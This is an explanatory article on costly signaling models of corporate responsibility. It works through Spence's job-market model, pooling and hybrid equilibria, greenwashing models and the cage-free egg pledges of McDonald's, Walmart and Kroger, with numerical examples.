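# Costly signaling models of corporate responsibility: when cosmetic measures pass for real investment, and what this implies for AI safety announcements

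## What makes responsible spending a signal?

Costly signaling models of corporate responsibility belong to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They deal with firms that claim to spend money on good conduct, such as humane farming or safe products, when the people who reward them for it cannot easily check. Researchers use them to work out when those people can learn something about a firm from what it does, and when a cheap imitation earns the same credit. AI developers' safety announcements raise the same problem, because few people outside a lab can see how much work went into what it announces.

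In September 2015 McDonald's announced that its 16,000 restaurants in the United States and Canada would use only cage-free eggs by 2025. At the time it bought about 2.1 billion eggs a year, of which only 13 million were cage-free, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *McDonald's cage-free egg switch will be a game changer*. Seven months later Walmart made the same promise for its US stores, with the same deadline, as Fortune (2016) reported. McDonald's (2024) announced that it had reached 100 percent in the United States two years early. But Walmart reports on its *Animal Welfare* page that the cage-free share of shell eggs sold in its US stores was 30.4 percent at the end of its 2026 fiscal year, and that the 2025 aim "was not achieved".

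In 2016, a reader comparing the two pledges could hardly have told which company would deliver. Walmart did make its goal subject to supply, affordability and customer demand. Those conditions look like a warning in hindsight, but a careful firm that fully intended to deliver might have set them too.

### Why the buyer cannot check

Economists classify goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. Clothes are search goods, because a buyer can inspect them in the shop. Wine is an experience good, because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it. Dulleck's *The Economics of Credence Goods* traces this distinction to Phillip Nelson in 1970. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Car repair is the usual example, because an owner whose car now works still does not know whether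 it needed the new part.

How a hen lived is a credence attribute of her egg, meaning that shoppers can't discover it even by eating the egg. An inspector can check by visiting the barn, but shoppers have to take someone's word for it. (The figures for McDonald's and Walmart above are the companies' own.) Shoppers therefore can't discipline a dishonest seller in the usual way. People who dislike a wine stop buying it, but people who buy mislabelled eggs have no bad experience to act on, so the seller keeps their business until someone else exposes the fraud.

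### Spence's job market

Buyers who cannot see a company's conduct may still infer it from something they can see. A signal is an observable action from which others infer something hidden. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) gives the standard account of when such inferences work. It concerns employers who cannot tell good applicants from poor ones when hiring.

The applicant is the sender, who knows a hidden fact and chooses the signal. The hidden fact, here the applicant's productivity, is the sender's type. The employer is the receiver, who sees the signal and responds to it. The receiver's belief is the probability it assigns to each type after seeing the signal.

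Suppose half the applicants produce 1 and half produce 2, and the employer pays each applicant whatever it expects that person to produce. Applicants can buy education, which in this example adds nothing to their output. A quantity y of education costs a low-productivity applicant y and a high-productivity applicant y/2, counting effort and time as well as fees. The employer believes that anyone with at least 1.5 units is the high type and everyone else is the low type. A low type who studies gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 they would get without studying. A high type who studies gets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. So only the high types study, and the employer's belief is correct. Any threshold between 1 and 2 gives the same result. Below 1 the low types would study too, and above 2 the high types would stop studying.

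The argument depends on education costing the two types different amounts. If it cost both types y, any threshold worth reaching for one would be worth reaching for the other, and the employer would learn nothing from a diploma. Spence discussed this difference in cost under the heading "A Critical Assumption", and economists now call it the single-crossing condition. The name comes from a graph that shows, for each type, the wage that would just compensate for each amount of education. The low type's line rises by 1 for every unit of education and the high type's by one half, so lines that start from the same point never meet again. Beyond that point, there is always some combination of education and wage that the high type would accept and the low type would refuse.

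A cage-free barn, though, costs much the same whoever orders it, so for responsible spending the difference between firms may have to come from what they gain. Spence noted that some people may enjoy education for its own sake, which in his model simply lowers its cost. Similarly, a committed firm values responsible conduct for itself as well as for the reward, and that value offsets part of its spending. A profit-only firm, which acts responsibly only when doing so is profitable, has no such offset. In general, then, the signal must either cost the low type more than the high type or benefit it less. The second condition is the one that matters in a game where profit-only firms can pass off cosmetic measures as real investment.

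Single crossing is necessary for a working signal but does not guarantee one. Spence imagined education available only in amounts of one or three units. Three units cost the high type 1.5, more than the extra wage, and one unit does not keep the low types out. Education therefore cannot work as a signal, even though it costs the high type less. A firm could face the same problem if its only options were issuing a press release or rebuilding its entire supply chain.

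His applicants also differ from a supermarket because, as he stated explicitly, they enter the market too rarely to build a reputation. The cost of signaling therefore has to make their signals credible, as a reputation otherwise would. A large retailer sells to the same people every week and can lose their business later, so some of the cost of a false signal may come only after somebody uncovers it.

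### Separating, pooling and hybrid equilibria

An equilibrium is an outcome in which nobody has a reason to change what they do. Each type of sender does the best it can given how the receiver responds, and the receiver's beliefs match what the senders do. Spence described it as a loop in which the employer sets wages based on its beliefs, the wages determine who studies, and the results of hiring confirm those beliefs or at least don't contradict them.

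The example has several such outcomes. In a separating equilibrium, the types act differently, so the receiver can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, they act alike and the receiver learns nothing. In a hybrid, or semi-separating, equilibrium, some but not all of the low types imitate the high types, so the receiver learns something. The table shows one separating, two pooling and one hybrid case, all calculated from Spence's costs.

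| Equilibrium | Education threshold | Who studies | Wage with / without education | Net gain, low / high type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating | 1.5 | All high types | 2 / 1 | 1 / 1.25 |
| Pooling, nobody studies | 1.5 | Nobody | 2 (never paid) / 1.5 | 1.5 / 1.5 |
| Pooling, everybody studies | 0.4 | Everybody | 1.5 / 1 (never paid) | 1.1 / 1.3 |
| Hybrid | 0.75 | All high types, one low type in three | 1.75 / 1 | 1 / 1.375 |

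In the hybrid case, a third of the low types study. Three quarters of the educated applicants are then high types, so the employer pays them 1.75 on average. After the cost of studying, a low type who studies keeps 1.75 − 0.75 = 1, the same as a low type who doesn't, so neither has a reason to switch. The diploma remains a useful but unreliable guide to an applicant's type.

Separation is not obviously the best of these outcomes for the applicants. If half are of each type, even the high types end up with 1.25, compared with 1.5 in a world without diplomas. Raising the threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 would cost them more without improving the employer's information. In Spence's example, the money buys nothing but the signal. Responsible spending is different because a cage-free barn helps the hens whether or not any shopper draws a conclusion from it.

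### Beliefs that nobody tests

The first two rows of the table have the same threshold, costs and applicants, but differ in what the employer believes about people without education. If the employer takes them for low types, the high types have to study to escape the low wage. If it takes them for an average mixture, it pays them 1.5, and nobody finds studying worthwhile. In the second case the employer also believes that an educated applicant would be worth 2, but no educated applicant turns up to test that belief. Spence called such beliefs confirmed in a "somewhat degenerate, but perfectly acceptable, sense".

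A signaling game can have several equilibria because results test the receiver's beliefs only about actions that people actually take. Different assumptions about the actions nobody takes can sustain different equilibria. Spence illustrated this with two groups of applicants, men and women, identical in productivity and costs. Employers could require 1.1 units of education from able men and 1.9 from able women, and their experience would confirm both rules indefinitely. By the same reasoning, two industries with equally committed firms might face quite different standards for proving that commitment.

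Game theorists often limit this freedom with a test called the intuitive criterion, under which observers attribute an unexpected action only to types who could conceivably gain from it. Suppose nobody studies and everybody earns 1.5, and then one applicant arrives with 0.75 units of education. A low type would net at most 1.25, even if the employer took that applicant for the best in the market, and so would do better not to study. A high type could net 1.625. The employer should therefore conclude that the applicant is a high type and pay 2. Other high types would then follow, and the pooling outcome would no longer hold. Real employers or shoppers may not reason this carefully.

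### Pledges, barns and audits

Firms have three quite different means of persuading people, and a single announcement often mixes them.

Cheap talk is a claim that costs the same, usually nothing, whether it is true or false. It can still carry information when both sides want the same result. Drivers, for example, believe each other's indicators because hardly anyone gains by misleading the car behind. But a firm that cares only about profit wants to pass for a committed one. In *Information Revelation Through Signalling*, Deori and Kulkarni (2022) studied costless messages in a game where the sender commits to a rule for sending them. They proved that the minimum number of types the receiver can correctly identify in any equilibrium depends only on the sender's preferences, which a longer or more solemn pledge does not change.

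The cage-free pledges were not pure cheap talk, because each had a number and a date that campaigners could check. The Humane League's *Here Are the Food Manufacturers That Kept Their Word to Animals* (2026) found that most manufacturers had kept the promise, while some had dropped it or stopped reporting. The group campaigns against cages and would like companies to suffer for breaking promises, but it is less clear how much they do. The grocery chain Kroger also set a goal of 100 percent cage-free by 2025, but Kroger's *Animal Welfare Policy* (2022) replaced it with about 70 percent by 2030.

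A costly signal requires the sender to give something up. Converting barns to cage-free housing is an example. Forsman Farms, a McDonald's supplier, had no cage-free housing when the switch began. A firm that does not care about hens can also convert its barns, so this kind of signal can be faked. It is informative only if the reward is too small to cover such a firm's costs.

Verifiable evidence, by contrast, is a record that a firm without the claimed conduct could not produce, and it may cost an honest firm very little. An independent audit of every barn comes close. Kroger asks some of its suppliers for an annual welfare audit by an outside company. Once buyers know that any cage-free firm could easily show such a record, they have grounds to suspect a firm that doesn't show one. They have much less reason for suspicion if audits are expensive, or if they have never heard of them. An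 audit also covers only what the auditor examined, and a supplier may pass by meeting an industry standard that permits cages.

### Rewarding the motive or the conduct

Buyers differ in whether they want to reward a company's conduct or its motives. Some want hens out of cages and do not mind why a company did it, while others want to support a company that cares. The same signal can serve one group well and the other badly.

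The egg pledges are weak evidence of motive. McDonald's attributed its 2015 decision to its customers' growing interest in where their food comes from. Kroger (2017) similarly said its customers were moving to cage-free eggs "at an increasing rate", then lowered its goal when they turned out to be moving slowly. A firm that cared only about profit would behave this way, but a committed grocer whose customers wanted cheap eggs might have done the same.

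Keeping the promise also does not prove that McDonald's cared more than Walmart. Much of the difference between them may lie in what the promise cost each company. A restaurant chain buys eggs as an ingredient and decides for all its customers at once, while a supermarket puts the cartons side by side and lets shoppers choose the cheaper one. Walmart's own figures fit this explanation. At Sam's Club, its warehouse chain, all the own-brand shell eggs are cage-free, against 67 percent of shell eggs overall. The food manufacturers that mostly kept their promises also buy eggs as an ingredient.

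Spence observed that if education raises output enough relative to its cost, everybody invests heavily in it, and it may stop working as a signal. The same applies to responsible spending. If cage-free eggs paid for themselves, every grocer would sell them. Shoppers who reward conduct should welcome this because the hens would be out of their cages, but those who reward motive could no longer tell which grocers cared.

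Buyers have reason to care about a firm's motive as well as its conduct, because motive helps to predict what the firm will do when nobody is looking or after the reward has gone. They can safely ignore motive if auditors can see everything that matters. Otherwise, they have to judge the firm's hidden conduct from its visible conduct, and for that they need to see it do something that a firm interested only in profit would have refused to do.

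## Why can cosmetic measures earn the same credit as real ones?

A firm interested only in profit would refuse to rebuild its barns if rebuilding cost more than the reward, but it has much less reason to refuse something that only looks like rebuilding. A grocer could convert one showcase barn and print a photograph of it on every egg carton. Shoppers couldn't tell this grocer from one that had converted all its barns, because they would see only the photograph, which costs both grocers the same.

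Some investments are harder to imitate than others. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) gives the example of decommissioning a coal boiler, which a communications team cannot do. People who live near the plant can see whether the chimney still smokes, but a customer in another country relies on the company's reports and may not be able to tell a real closure from a well-written account of one.

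### The reference game

A small game makes it possible to calculate what happens when observers can't see the difference. It has two types of firm: a share φ are committed, and the rest are profit-only. Each firm chooses one of three actions:

- It can do nothing, at no cost.
- It can take a cosmetic measure, which costs k.
- It can make a real investment, which costs C. A committed firm recovers v of this cost, because it values the conduct for itself.

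Observers, who may be customers, investors, staff or regulators, see whether a firm claims to be investing but not whether the claim is true. They pay R to a firm if they are sure its investment is real. If they are unsure, they pay R times the probability that it is real, and they pay nothing to a firm that makes no claim. Nobody checks claims in this version of the game, so a firm that makes a false one risks neither exposure nor a penalty.

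The examples use the illustrative values R = 100, k = 20, C = 120, v = 105 and φ = 0.3. A real investment costs a committed firm a net C − v = 120 − 105 = 15, so even that firm won't invest unless the reward is at least 15. The table shows what each action earns when a claim brings in 100 and when it brings in 30.

| Action | Profit-only firm, reward 100 | Committed firm, reward 100 | Profit-only firm, reward 30 | Committed firm, reward 30 |
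|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cosmetic measure | 80 | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Real investment | −20 | 85 | −90 | 15 |

Suppose observers believe every claim and pay 100 for it. They would be right only if profit-only firms stayed silent. But a profit-only firm earns 0 by staying silent and 80 by using a cosmetic measure, so it imitates. Separation therefore fails, and would hold only if the cosmetic measure cost at least as much as the 100 reward.

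Once every profit-only firm imitates the committed firms, only 30 claims in 100 are true, and observers who know this give each claim 30 in credit. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which a committed firm nets 15, an imitator nets 10, and neither would do better by dropping its claim. If observers could recognise the committed firm, it would net 85.

The committed firm invests for real only because real investment costs it 15, while a cosmetic measure costs it 20. Observers reward both equally, so the firm earns 5 more from real investment whatever the reward. Doubling R would make claims more attractive to every firm without giving any firm a stronger reason to make its claim true.

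The game also has a bleaker equilibrium, in which observers assume that every claim is false and reward none, so no firm makes one. As in Spence's job market, observers never see evidence that would correct their belief. The intuitive criterion doesn't rule out this equilibrium, because both types of firm could gain from an unexpected claim if observers believed it.

### When only some firms imitate

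Pooling requires enough committed firms that a claim earns more than a cosmetic measure costs, even when every firm makes the claim. Suppose only 10 firms in 100 are committed, so that φ = 0.1, and a cosmetic measure costs 20. If all 90 profit-only firms imitated the committed ones, a claim would earn 10, and each imitator would lose 10. If none of them imitated, a claim would earn 100, and any one of them could gain 80 by imitating.

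In equilibrium, a claim earns exactly 20, because a profit-only firm then does equally well with or without one. This requires one claim in five to be true, so the 10 committed firms have 40 imitators, about 44% of the profit-only firms, while the other 50 do nothing. Each committed firm nets 20 − 15 = 5. In symbols, belief in a claim is k/R = 0.2, and the share of profit-only firms that imitate is φ(R − k) / ((1 − φ)k).

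Firms can arrive at 40 imitators without doing this calculation. Faking is profitable while fewer than 40 firms imitate, so others join in, and it loses money above 40, so some give up. *Why do firms choose to greenwash* (Ille and Sanchez Carrera, 2025) uses an evolutionary model to study firms that may mimic green behaviour. When some firms succeed at this, others follow, according to a report on the research in AUCToday, a publication of the American University in Cairo. In the reference game, imitation stops spreading at 40 firms because each new imitator lowers the value of every claim.

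As long as fewer than 20% of firms are committed, observers' credence in a claim doesn't depend on the exact share. If 5 firms in 100 were committed, 20 others would imitate them, and one claim in five would still be true. Observers would see half as many claims as before, but they would have no reason to trust each one less.

Wu, Zhang and Xie describe a hybrid equilibrium of the same form in *Bad Greenwashing, Good Greenwashing*, although observers in their model see part of a firm's actual spending. The responsible firm always behaves the same way, and the profit-only firm sometimes imitates it. Consumers pay a firm that behaves this way the full reward multiplied by the probability that it is responsible, which is higher than the prior. They show that the responsible firm always prefers full separation to this outcome.

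The cost of a cosmetic measure, k, determines which kind of equilibrium appears. The next table again assumes that 30 in 100 firms are committed, and changes only k. It omits the equilibrium in which nobody believes any claim, except in the first row.

| Cost of a cosmetic measure (k) | Imitators among the 70 profit-only firms | Reward for a claim | Committed firm's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None, as nobody makes a claim | 0 | 0 |
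| 20 | 70 | 30 | 15 |
| 40 | 45 | 40 | 25 |
| 60 | 20 | 60 | 45 |
| 110 | 0 | 100 | 85 |

Rhodes and Wilson (2017) found a similar progression in *False Advertising*, which models a monopolist that knows whether its product is good or bad. The seller sets a price and makes a claim about the product's quality, and a policymaker penalizes false claims. The penalty can also include the direct cost of making a false claim, which k measures here. When the penalty is small, the seller of a bad product always lies, so buyers learn nothing from the claim. When the penalty is moderate, this seller sometimes lies, and when it is large, this seller never lies.

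### When real investment disappears

The first row of the table differs from the rest because even the committed firm prefers the cosmetic measure, which costs 10, to a real investment, which costs 15. Every claim would then be false, so observers would pay nothing for claims and no firm would spend even 10 to make one.

The same thing happens if cosmetic measures still cost 20 but committed firms care a little less. If v falls from 105 to 95, a real investment costs a committed firm a net 25. Observers would be willing to pay 100 for it, which would leave the firm with 75. But whatever observers pay for a claim, the firm keeps 5 more by faking it. In general, real investment disappears when C − v is greater than k. This condition does not depend on R, so real investment would not increase even if the public cared ten times as much.

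*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic account of how a market can fail in this way. Owners of used cars know how good their cars are, but buyers don't. In its example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car should be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell. Average quality is then 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so they refuse to pay 1. If the price falls to 0.75, owners of cars worth more than that stop selling too, and average quality falls again. At any price, buyers value the average car on offer at less than the price, so no cars are sold.

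Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both what cheated buyers lose and the honest business that dishonest sellers drive away. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silent Greenwashing* (2024) applies this reasoning to environmental claims and argues that if dirty producers can pass for clean ones, they can drive clean production out of the market no matter how much consumers care about the environment.

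The analogy between Akerlof's used-car market and the reference game is close but depends on costs. In Akerlof's market, the owners of good cars give up the most by selling, so the best cars leave first. With the reference game's original numbers, the committed firm pays less than any other firm to make a claim, 15 against 20, so it would leave last. If real investment cost it more than faking, it would leave first. Even then, unlike Akerlof's car owner, the firm chooses its own quality, so it would switch to false claims before it stopped making claims altogether.

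Akerlof also noted that when buyers judge by an average, most of the return to good quality goes to the sellers as a group. In the pooling outcome with 100 firms, 30 invest for real. If one imitator replaced its cosmetic measure with a real investment, it would spend another 100. Once observers learned of the new average, each firm's reward would rise from 30 to 31. The total reward would rise by 100, with 1 going to the firm that made the investment and 99 to the other firms.

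Total collapse is probably unrealistic for a real industry, because firms differ in how much they care. Suppose that 10 of the 30 committed firms have a v of 105 and the other 20 have a v of 95. The second group will never invest for real if they can fake it, so they behave like profit-only firms. That leaves 10 real investors and 40 imitators among the 100 firms, as in the hybrid case. If observers could tell real investment from cosmetic measures, every firm with a v above 20 would invest for real, including all 30 committed firms. When observers can't, only firms with a v above 100 do. Most of the lost investment would therefore have come from firms that care somewhat but need the reward to make real investment worthwhile.

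A firm might also dislike lying. *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals* (Streb and Torrens, 2012) models people who care about what they say as well as about the results, which makes talk costly for them. In the reference game, a committed firm with a v of 95 would return to real investment if its dislike of making a false claim exceeded 5. This makes the lemons outcome less likely in industries where the people who write the claims also see the barns.

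The collapse also depends on what observers want to reward. The example so far assumes they pay for real investment. If they paid for good motives instead, as some shoppers do, then with a v of 95 all 100 firms would take the cosmetic measure and no hens would leave their cages. Observers would know that 30 of the firms were committed, so they would pay each firm 30, and each would net 10.

### Altruistic and opportunistic firms

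*Pretending to be socially responsible?* (Catalão-Lopes, Pina and Costa, 2023) analyzes a game in which consumers care about firms' motives. Altruistic firms want consumers to know their nature, while opportunistic firms want to hide it. Consumers judge which kind a firm is by how much it invests in social responsibility. If they conclude that the firm is altruistic, they buy more. If they suspect an ulterior motive, their demand rises less and may fall.

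In one costly signaling model of when altruistic firms can set themselves apart, consumers' premiums and penalties are not equally effective at getting firms to reveal whether they are altruistic. This matters to anyone who hopes to discipline firms through shopping, because rewarding good firms and punishing fakes can sound like the same strategy.

The reference game, although simpler than theirs, also treats the two differently. Consider the earlier case of 30 committed firms with a v of 105, but with consumers who resent fakery. A claim would cost the firm 60 in lost business if consumers were sure it was cosmetic, and would still earn 100 if they were sure it was real. Unsure consumers average the two, weighted by how likely each is. If all 70 profit-only firms imitated, a claim would lose 12, so most of them stop, leaving 30 imitators alongside the 30 committed firms. Half of all claims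 are then true, and a claim earns 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20.

Resentment has made claims more reliable by removing 40 of the 70 imitators, but it has also cut each committed firm's net gain from 15 to 5. Consumers can't tell which firms are faking, so half of their resentment falls on committed firms. If consumers had instead raised the premium by 60, to 160, a claim would earn 48 and each committed firm would net 33. But all 70 profit-only firms would still imitate, so claims would be as unreliable as before.

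### Correct beliefs and lost rewards

Cosmetic claims don't fool observers in the pooling outcome, where they expect 30 claims in 100 to be real and 30 are. Shoppers, for example, have seen plenty of pictures of happy hens and discount them. Observers pay 100 firms 30 each, a total of 3,000. If they could tell which 30 firms were committed, they would pay those firms 100 each, which is also 3,000, so they get the same amount of real investment for the same money either way.

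The 30 committed firms bear the loss. Each nets 70 less than it would if observers could recognise it as committed, for a total of 2,100. The 70 imitators keep only 700 of that and spend the other 1,400 on cosmetic measures that do nothing for hens. In the hybrid case with 10 committed firms, those firms lose 800 in total, and all of it is wasted because the 40 imitators spend 800 on cosmetic measures and end up no better off than if they had stayed silent.

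Observers who are right on average can still be wrong about a particular firm. For example, a shopper who pays an imitator 30 has bought nothing. *Deceptive Advertising with Rational Buyers* analyses this possibility for credence goods and describes pooling equilibria in which sellers of poor goods deceive a buyer who uses all the available information correctly.

For the same reason, a false claim that raises sales does not prove that customers are naive. Rhodes and Wilson cite research showing that false advertising increases demand. In their model, it does so even when all buyers are fully rational, as long as sellers of bad products lie only some of the time. In the hybrid case, observers likewise raise their estimate of the chance that a firm is committed from 10% to 20% after seeing a claim. The higher estimate is correct even though four in five claims are false.

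Buyers might benefit from some false advertising. Rhodes and Wilson show that false claims make buyers doubt all claims, which forces a monopolist to lower its price, and that the lower price can outweigh the harm from bad purchases. They mention the maker of Nurofen, which sold four painkillers in Australia for specific kinds of pain at twice the price of its ordinary product, although they were effectively identical. The company made an estimated 45 million Australian dollars from this and was fined 6 million. They argue that such a moderate fine may have been about right, depending on the details of the market. This benefit cannot arise in the reference game, because observers always give credit equal to the value they expect to receive. Rhodes and Wilson also accept that false claims can reduce investment in quality, which is the more serious concern when the product is responsible conduct.

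Some observers surely take claims at face value. If half did so in the pooling outcome, a claim would earn 65 on average. The imitator would net 45 and the committed firm 50, so both would gain at the expense of the trusting half. If v were 95, trusting observers would still make claims worthwhile, so all 100 firms would make them, but none would make the real investment.

In *Green and guilty*, Boffa, De Bortoli and Nicolodi (2026) reached a more hopeful result about naive consumers, finding that firms exaggerate more but also invest more when consumers are easier to fool. In their model, each firm chooses how much to invest and how far to exaggerate. Consumers form an impression between the truth and the firm's message, and the less sophisticated they are, the closer it is to the message. Investment and exaggeration both attract customers, and having more customers makes each more worthwhile,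 so the two rise together. If investment and exaggeration cost the same and consumers give equal weight to truth and message, a firm overstates its investment by half.

The two models reach different results because they make different assumptions about faking. Boffa and colleagues assume that exaggeration costs more the further it departs from the truth, and that consumers can partly see the truth. A given claim costs less for a firm that has done more real work, because less of the claim is false. In the reference game, a cosmetic measure costs 20 whether or not the firm has ever improved a barn, and it replaces real work entirely. Their assumption seems to fit a company that exaggerates real progress, while the reference game fits one that has made none.

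In the pooling outcome, a committed firm would pay up to 70 to prove that its investment was real. *The Role of Public Information in Corporate Social Responsibility* considers how a firm could partner with a campaigning organisation to commit itself in advance not to distort what consumers learn about its practices.

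## How much must a responsible firm spend to deter imitators?

In the reference game, a committed firm can't prove its commitment by investing more, because a cosmetic measure costs an imitator 20 no matter how much real work it stands in for. If observers can see some of the real work, an imitator has to actually do that part. The committed firm can then prove its commitment by doing more of the visible work, which makes imitation more expensive. Wu and colleagues (Management Science, 2020) worked out when this is worthwhile for the firm.

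### What an imitator has to copy

A firm in their model carries out many responsible activities, and customers see only a share α of them, called the firm's transparency. An egg company's customers, for example, might know how its hens are housed but not how they are transported or slaughtered. The firm chooses one level of effort, x, for the visible activities and another, y, for the hidden ones. If applying effort z to all activities costs c(z), the firm's total cost is αc(x) + (1 − α)c(y).

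A profit-only firm keeps its hidden activity, y, at zero because nobody would reward it for spending there. To pass for a committed firm, it matches that firm's visible activity, x. This imitation involves real work, because the hens that customers know about do leave their cages. The firm misleads customers only about its motive and, by implication, about everything they cannot see.

Customers reward a firm for its motive, paying R if they are sure it is committed and φR if they learn nothing about its motive from its conduct. The committed firm also gets satisfaction from each unit of effort, visible or hidden.

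Suppose that c(z) = z²/32, that each unit of effort is worth 5 to the committed firm, and that R = 100. If customers already knew the firm was committed, it would raise its effort until the next unit cost as much as it was worth. The next unit costs z/16, so the firm would stop at z = 80, its undistorted level. This effort costs 6,400/32 = 200 and gives the firm 400 in satisfaction, so it would come out 200 ahead even without a reward. The committed firm in the reference game, by contrast, needed a reward of at least 15 before it would invest.

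### Three levels of transparency

A profit-only firm that copies the visible work pays αc(x) and gains R. It therefore stays out if

αc(x) ≥ R.

At the undistorted level, copying costs 200α, which reaches 100 when α = 0.5. So if customers can see at least half of what firms do, the committed firm can act as it would have anyway, and no other firm will find it worth copying. Wu and colleagues call this cheap signaling.

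If customers see only a quarter of the activities, copying the undistorted level costs 50, and a profit-only firm would pay that for a reward of 100. To deter it, the committed firm has to raise its visible effort until c(x) = 400, which happens at about 113. The extra 33 units cost the firm more than they are worth to it. Its net satisfaction from the visible quarter of its activities falls from 50 to about 41, so this costly signaling takes away roughly 9. Its hidden effort stays at 80. The firm is still much better off, because it collects the full reward.

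A committed firm must spend more to prove itself when customers see less of what it does. At α = 0.1 it would have to reach 179 on the few activities customers can see, at a loss of 31. It could instead pool with the profit-only firms by staying at 80, letting them copy it, and accepting the average reward φR. If 80% of firms are committed, pooling loses it 20 of the 100 it would earn if customers recognised it. That is less than 31, so it is better off tolerating the imitators. If only 30% are committed, it would lose 70 by pooling, so it is better off taking the loss of 31 to distinguish itself.

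| Transparency (α) | Visible effort that deters imitation | Cost of proof to a committed firm | Outcome if φ = 0.8 | Outcome if φ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 566 | 74 | Pooling | Pooling |
| 0.10 | 179 | 31 | Pooling | Separation by overspending |
| 0.25 | 113 | 9 | Separation by overspending | Separation by overspending |
| 0.50 | 80 | 0 | Undistorted separation | Undistorted separation |
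| 0.80 | 63 | 0 | Undistorted separation | Undistorted separation |

Under these assumptions, proving its commitment costs the committed firm 200(√0.5 − √α)² whenever transparency, α, is below 0.5. Pooling costs it (1 − φ)R. The two costs are equal when α = (1 − √(1 − φ))²/2, and pooling holds below that threshold. The threshold is about 0.15 when φ = 0.8 and about 0.013 when φ = 0.3.

### The imitator's cost does the work

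The no-imitation condition depends on what an imitator would have to spend and what it would gain, not on what the committed firm sacrifices. At α = 0.8, a profit-only firm would have to spend 160 to gain 100. The committed firm sacrifices nothing to deter it, because it values the spending itself and would choose that level anyway.

This differs from Spence's job market, where education had no value in itself and able applicants had to spend money on even the least education that would set them apart. It also means that how much a responsible firm has sacrificed is a poor test of its principles. Customers learn more by asking what the same visible conduct would have cost a firm that cared only about profit, and whether the reward would have covered that cost.

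The committed firm's values still matter because they determine how much it would do with no imitators to deter. If each unit were worth 10 to it instead of 5, it would choose a level of 160, and copying an eighth of that would cost an imitator 100. Distortion would then end at α = 0.125. Strongly committed firms can therefore separate themselves without overspending in some markets where mildly committed firms would have to overspend.

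All this assumes that visible work costs both kinds of firm the same. A profit-only firm with better suppliers might pay half as much. At α = 0.5, the committed firm would then need a visible level of 113 instead of 80 to deter it, and a customer who judged the committed firm only by its spending would not know why it was spending more.

### Why imitation survives among sincere firms

In this model, imitators survive over a much wider range of transparency when most firms are sincere than when few are. Customers in a mostly sincere industry give every firm nearly full credit, so a committed firm gains little by proving itself. When few firms are committed, customers discount every firm's claims heavily, and the committed ones are willing to spend heavily to distinguish themselves.

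In an industry of 100 firms with α = 0.1, if 80 are committed, all 100 keep their visible effort at 80. Each of the 20 imitators spends 20 and collects 80, for a profit of 60. If only 30 are committed, those firms raise their visible effort to 179 and the other 70 stop imitating. Nothing makes the imitators stop in the industry with 80 committed firms. But it has fewer profit-only firms, so a customer there is still less likely to pay one by mistake than if all 70 were imitating in the other industry. As φ approaches 1, the pooling threshold approaches 0.5, and the range in which firms overspend to separate almost vanishes.

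### Which equilibrium should observers expect?

Both a pooling and a separating equilibrium exist at α = 0.1 and φ = 0.8. In the separating equilibrium, customers assume that any firm whose visible effort is below 179 cares only about profit, so committed firms supply 179 and customers never see evidence against their assumption. To predict pooling, Wu and colleagues need a rule for choosing between the two equilibria. They use the undefeated equilibrium, which Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1993) proposed in *Belief-based refinements in signalling games*.

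The rule compares whole equilibria. Suppose that no type takes a certain action in the first equilibrium, but some types take it in the second, where all of those types do at least as well as in the first and at least one does better. An observer who sees the action should then believe that one of those types took it. If the first equilibrium holds only because observers believe something else, the second defeats it.

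In the example, no firm chooses a visible level of 80 in the separating equilibrium, but every firm does in the pooling equilibrium, and all of them earn more there. The committed firm nets 280 instead of about 269, and the profit-only firm nets 60 instead of nothing. A customer who sees a firm at 80 should therefore take it for an average firm and pay it 80. The committed firm then has no reason to overspend. With only two types, applying the rule means checking which equilibrium the committed firm prefers.

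Under the intuitive criterion, the more familiar test, the outcome would be separation however rare the profit-only firms were. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) sets out the standard objection, which is due to the economist Joseph Stiglitz. The objection applies directly to the lone applicant with 0.75 units of education in Spence's job market, whom the employer should pay 2 under the criterion.

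But if high types now study, the employer should infer that anyone who doesn't is a low type and pay them 1. Low types would then rather get 0.75 units of education themselves, since 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 is more than 1. Once everybody is educated, the employer goes back to paying the average of 1.5, and a high type keeps 1.5 − 0.375 = 1.125, less than before anyone studied. A high type who foresaw this would not have studied. The intuitive criterion doesn't account for this because it changes the employer's belief about educated applicants but not about uneducated ones.

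The difference is largest when low types are rare. If one applicant in a hundred is a low type, pooling pays everyone 1.99. The cheapest separation leaves a high type with 1.5, so under the intuitive criterion high types spend 0.5 on the signal to avoid losing 0.01. Zeng finds that high types do at least as well by pooling as by separating whenever low types make up half the applicants or fewer.

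Zeng also works through a case with three types of worker, which is closer to an industry where firms care to different degrees. If all three pool, each nets 2.1. In another equilibrium, the top and middle types study and the bottom type does not, so the top type nets 2.13 and the middle type 1.85. The middle type would prefer that all three pool, but once the top type studies, the middle type would net only 1.36 by pooling with the bottom type, so it studies too. A moderately responsible�firm could likewise end up overspending only because its most committed rivals had started to.

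There is some experimental evidence for the undefeated rule. Schmidt and Buell (2014), in *Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry*, ran experiments on decisions in which a firm knows more than an outside investor. They report that the intuitive criterion predicted choices poorly and that the undefeated rule did better. Shoppers judging a company's responsibility may behave differently from investors judging its operations, but the result gives Wu and colleagues a reason besides convenience to use the undefeated rule.

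### When the firm cannot afford to prove itself

So far, the committed firm could spend whatever deterrence required. Wu and colleagues also consider a firm with a fixed budget B for all its responsible activities. An imitator never needs to spend more than B to match it. If B is smaller than the reward R, imitation is always profitable, and no division of the budget lets customers tell the two firms apart. For example, if the reward is 100, a committed firm with a budget of 90 cannot prove its motive even by spending all of it where customers can see. Deterrence depends on the budget relative to the reward, so a small firm need not be at a disadvantage, but a firm that is short of cash for its size will be.

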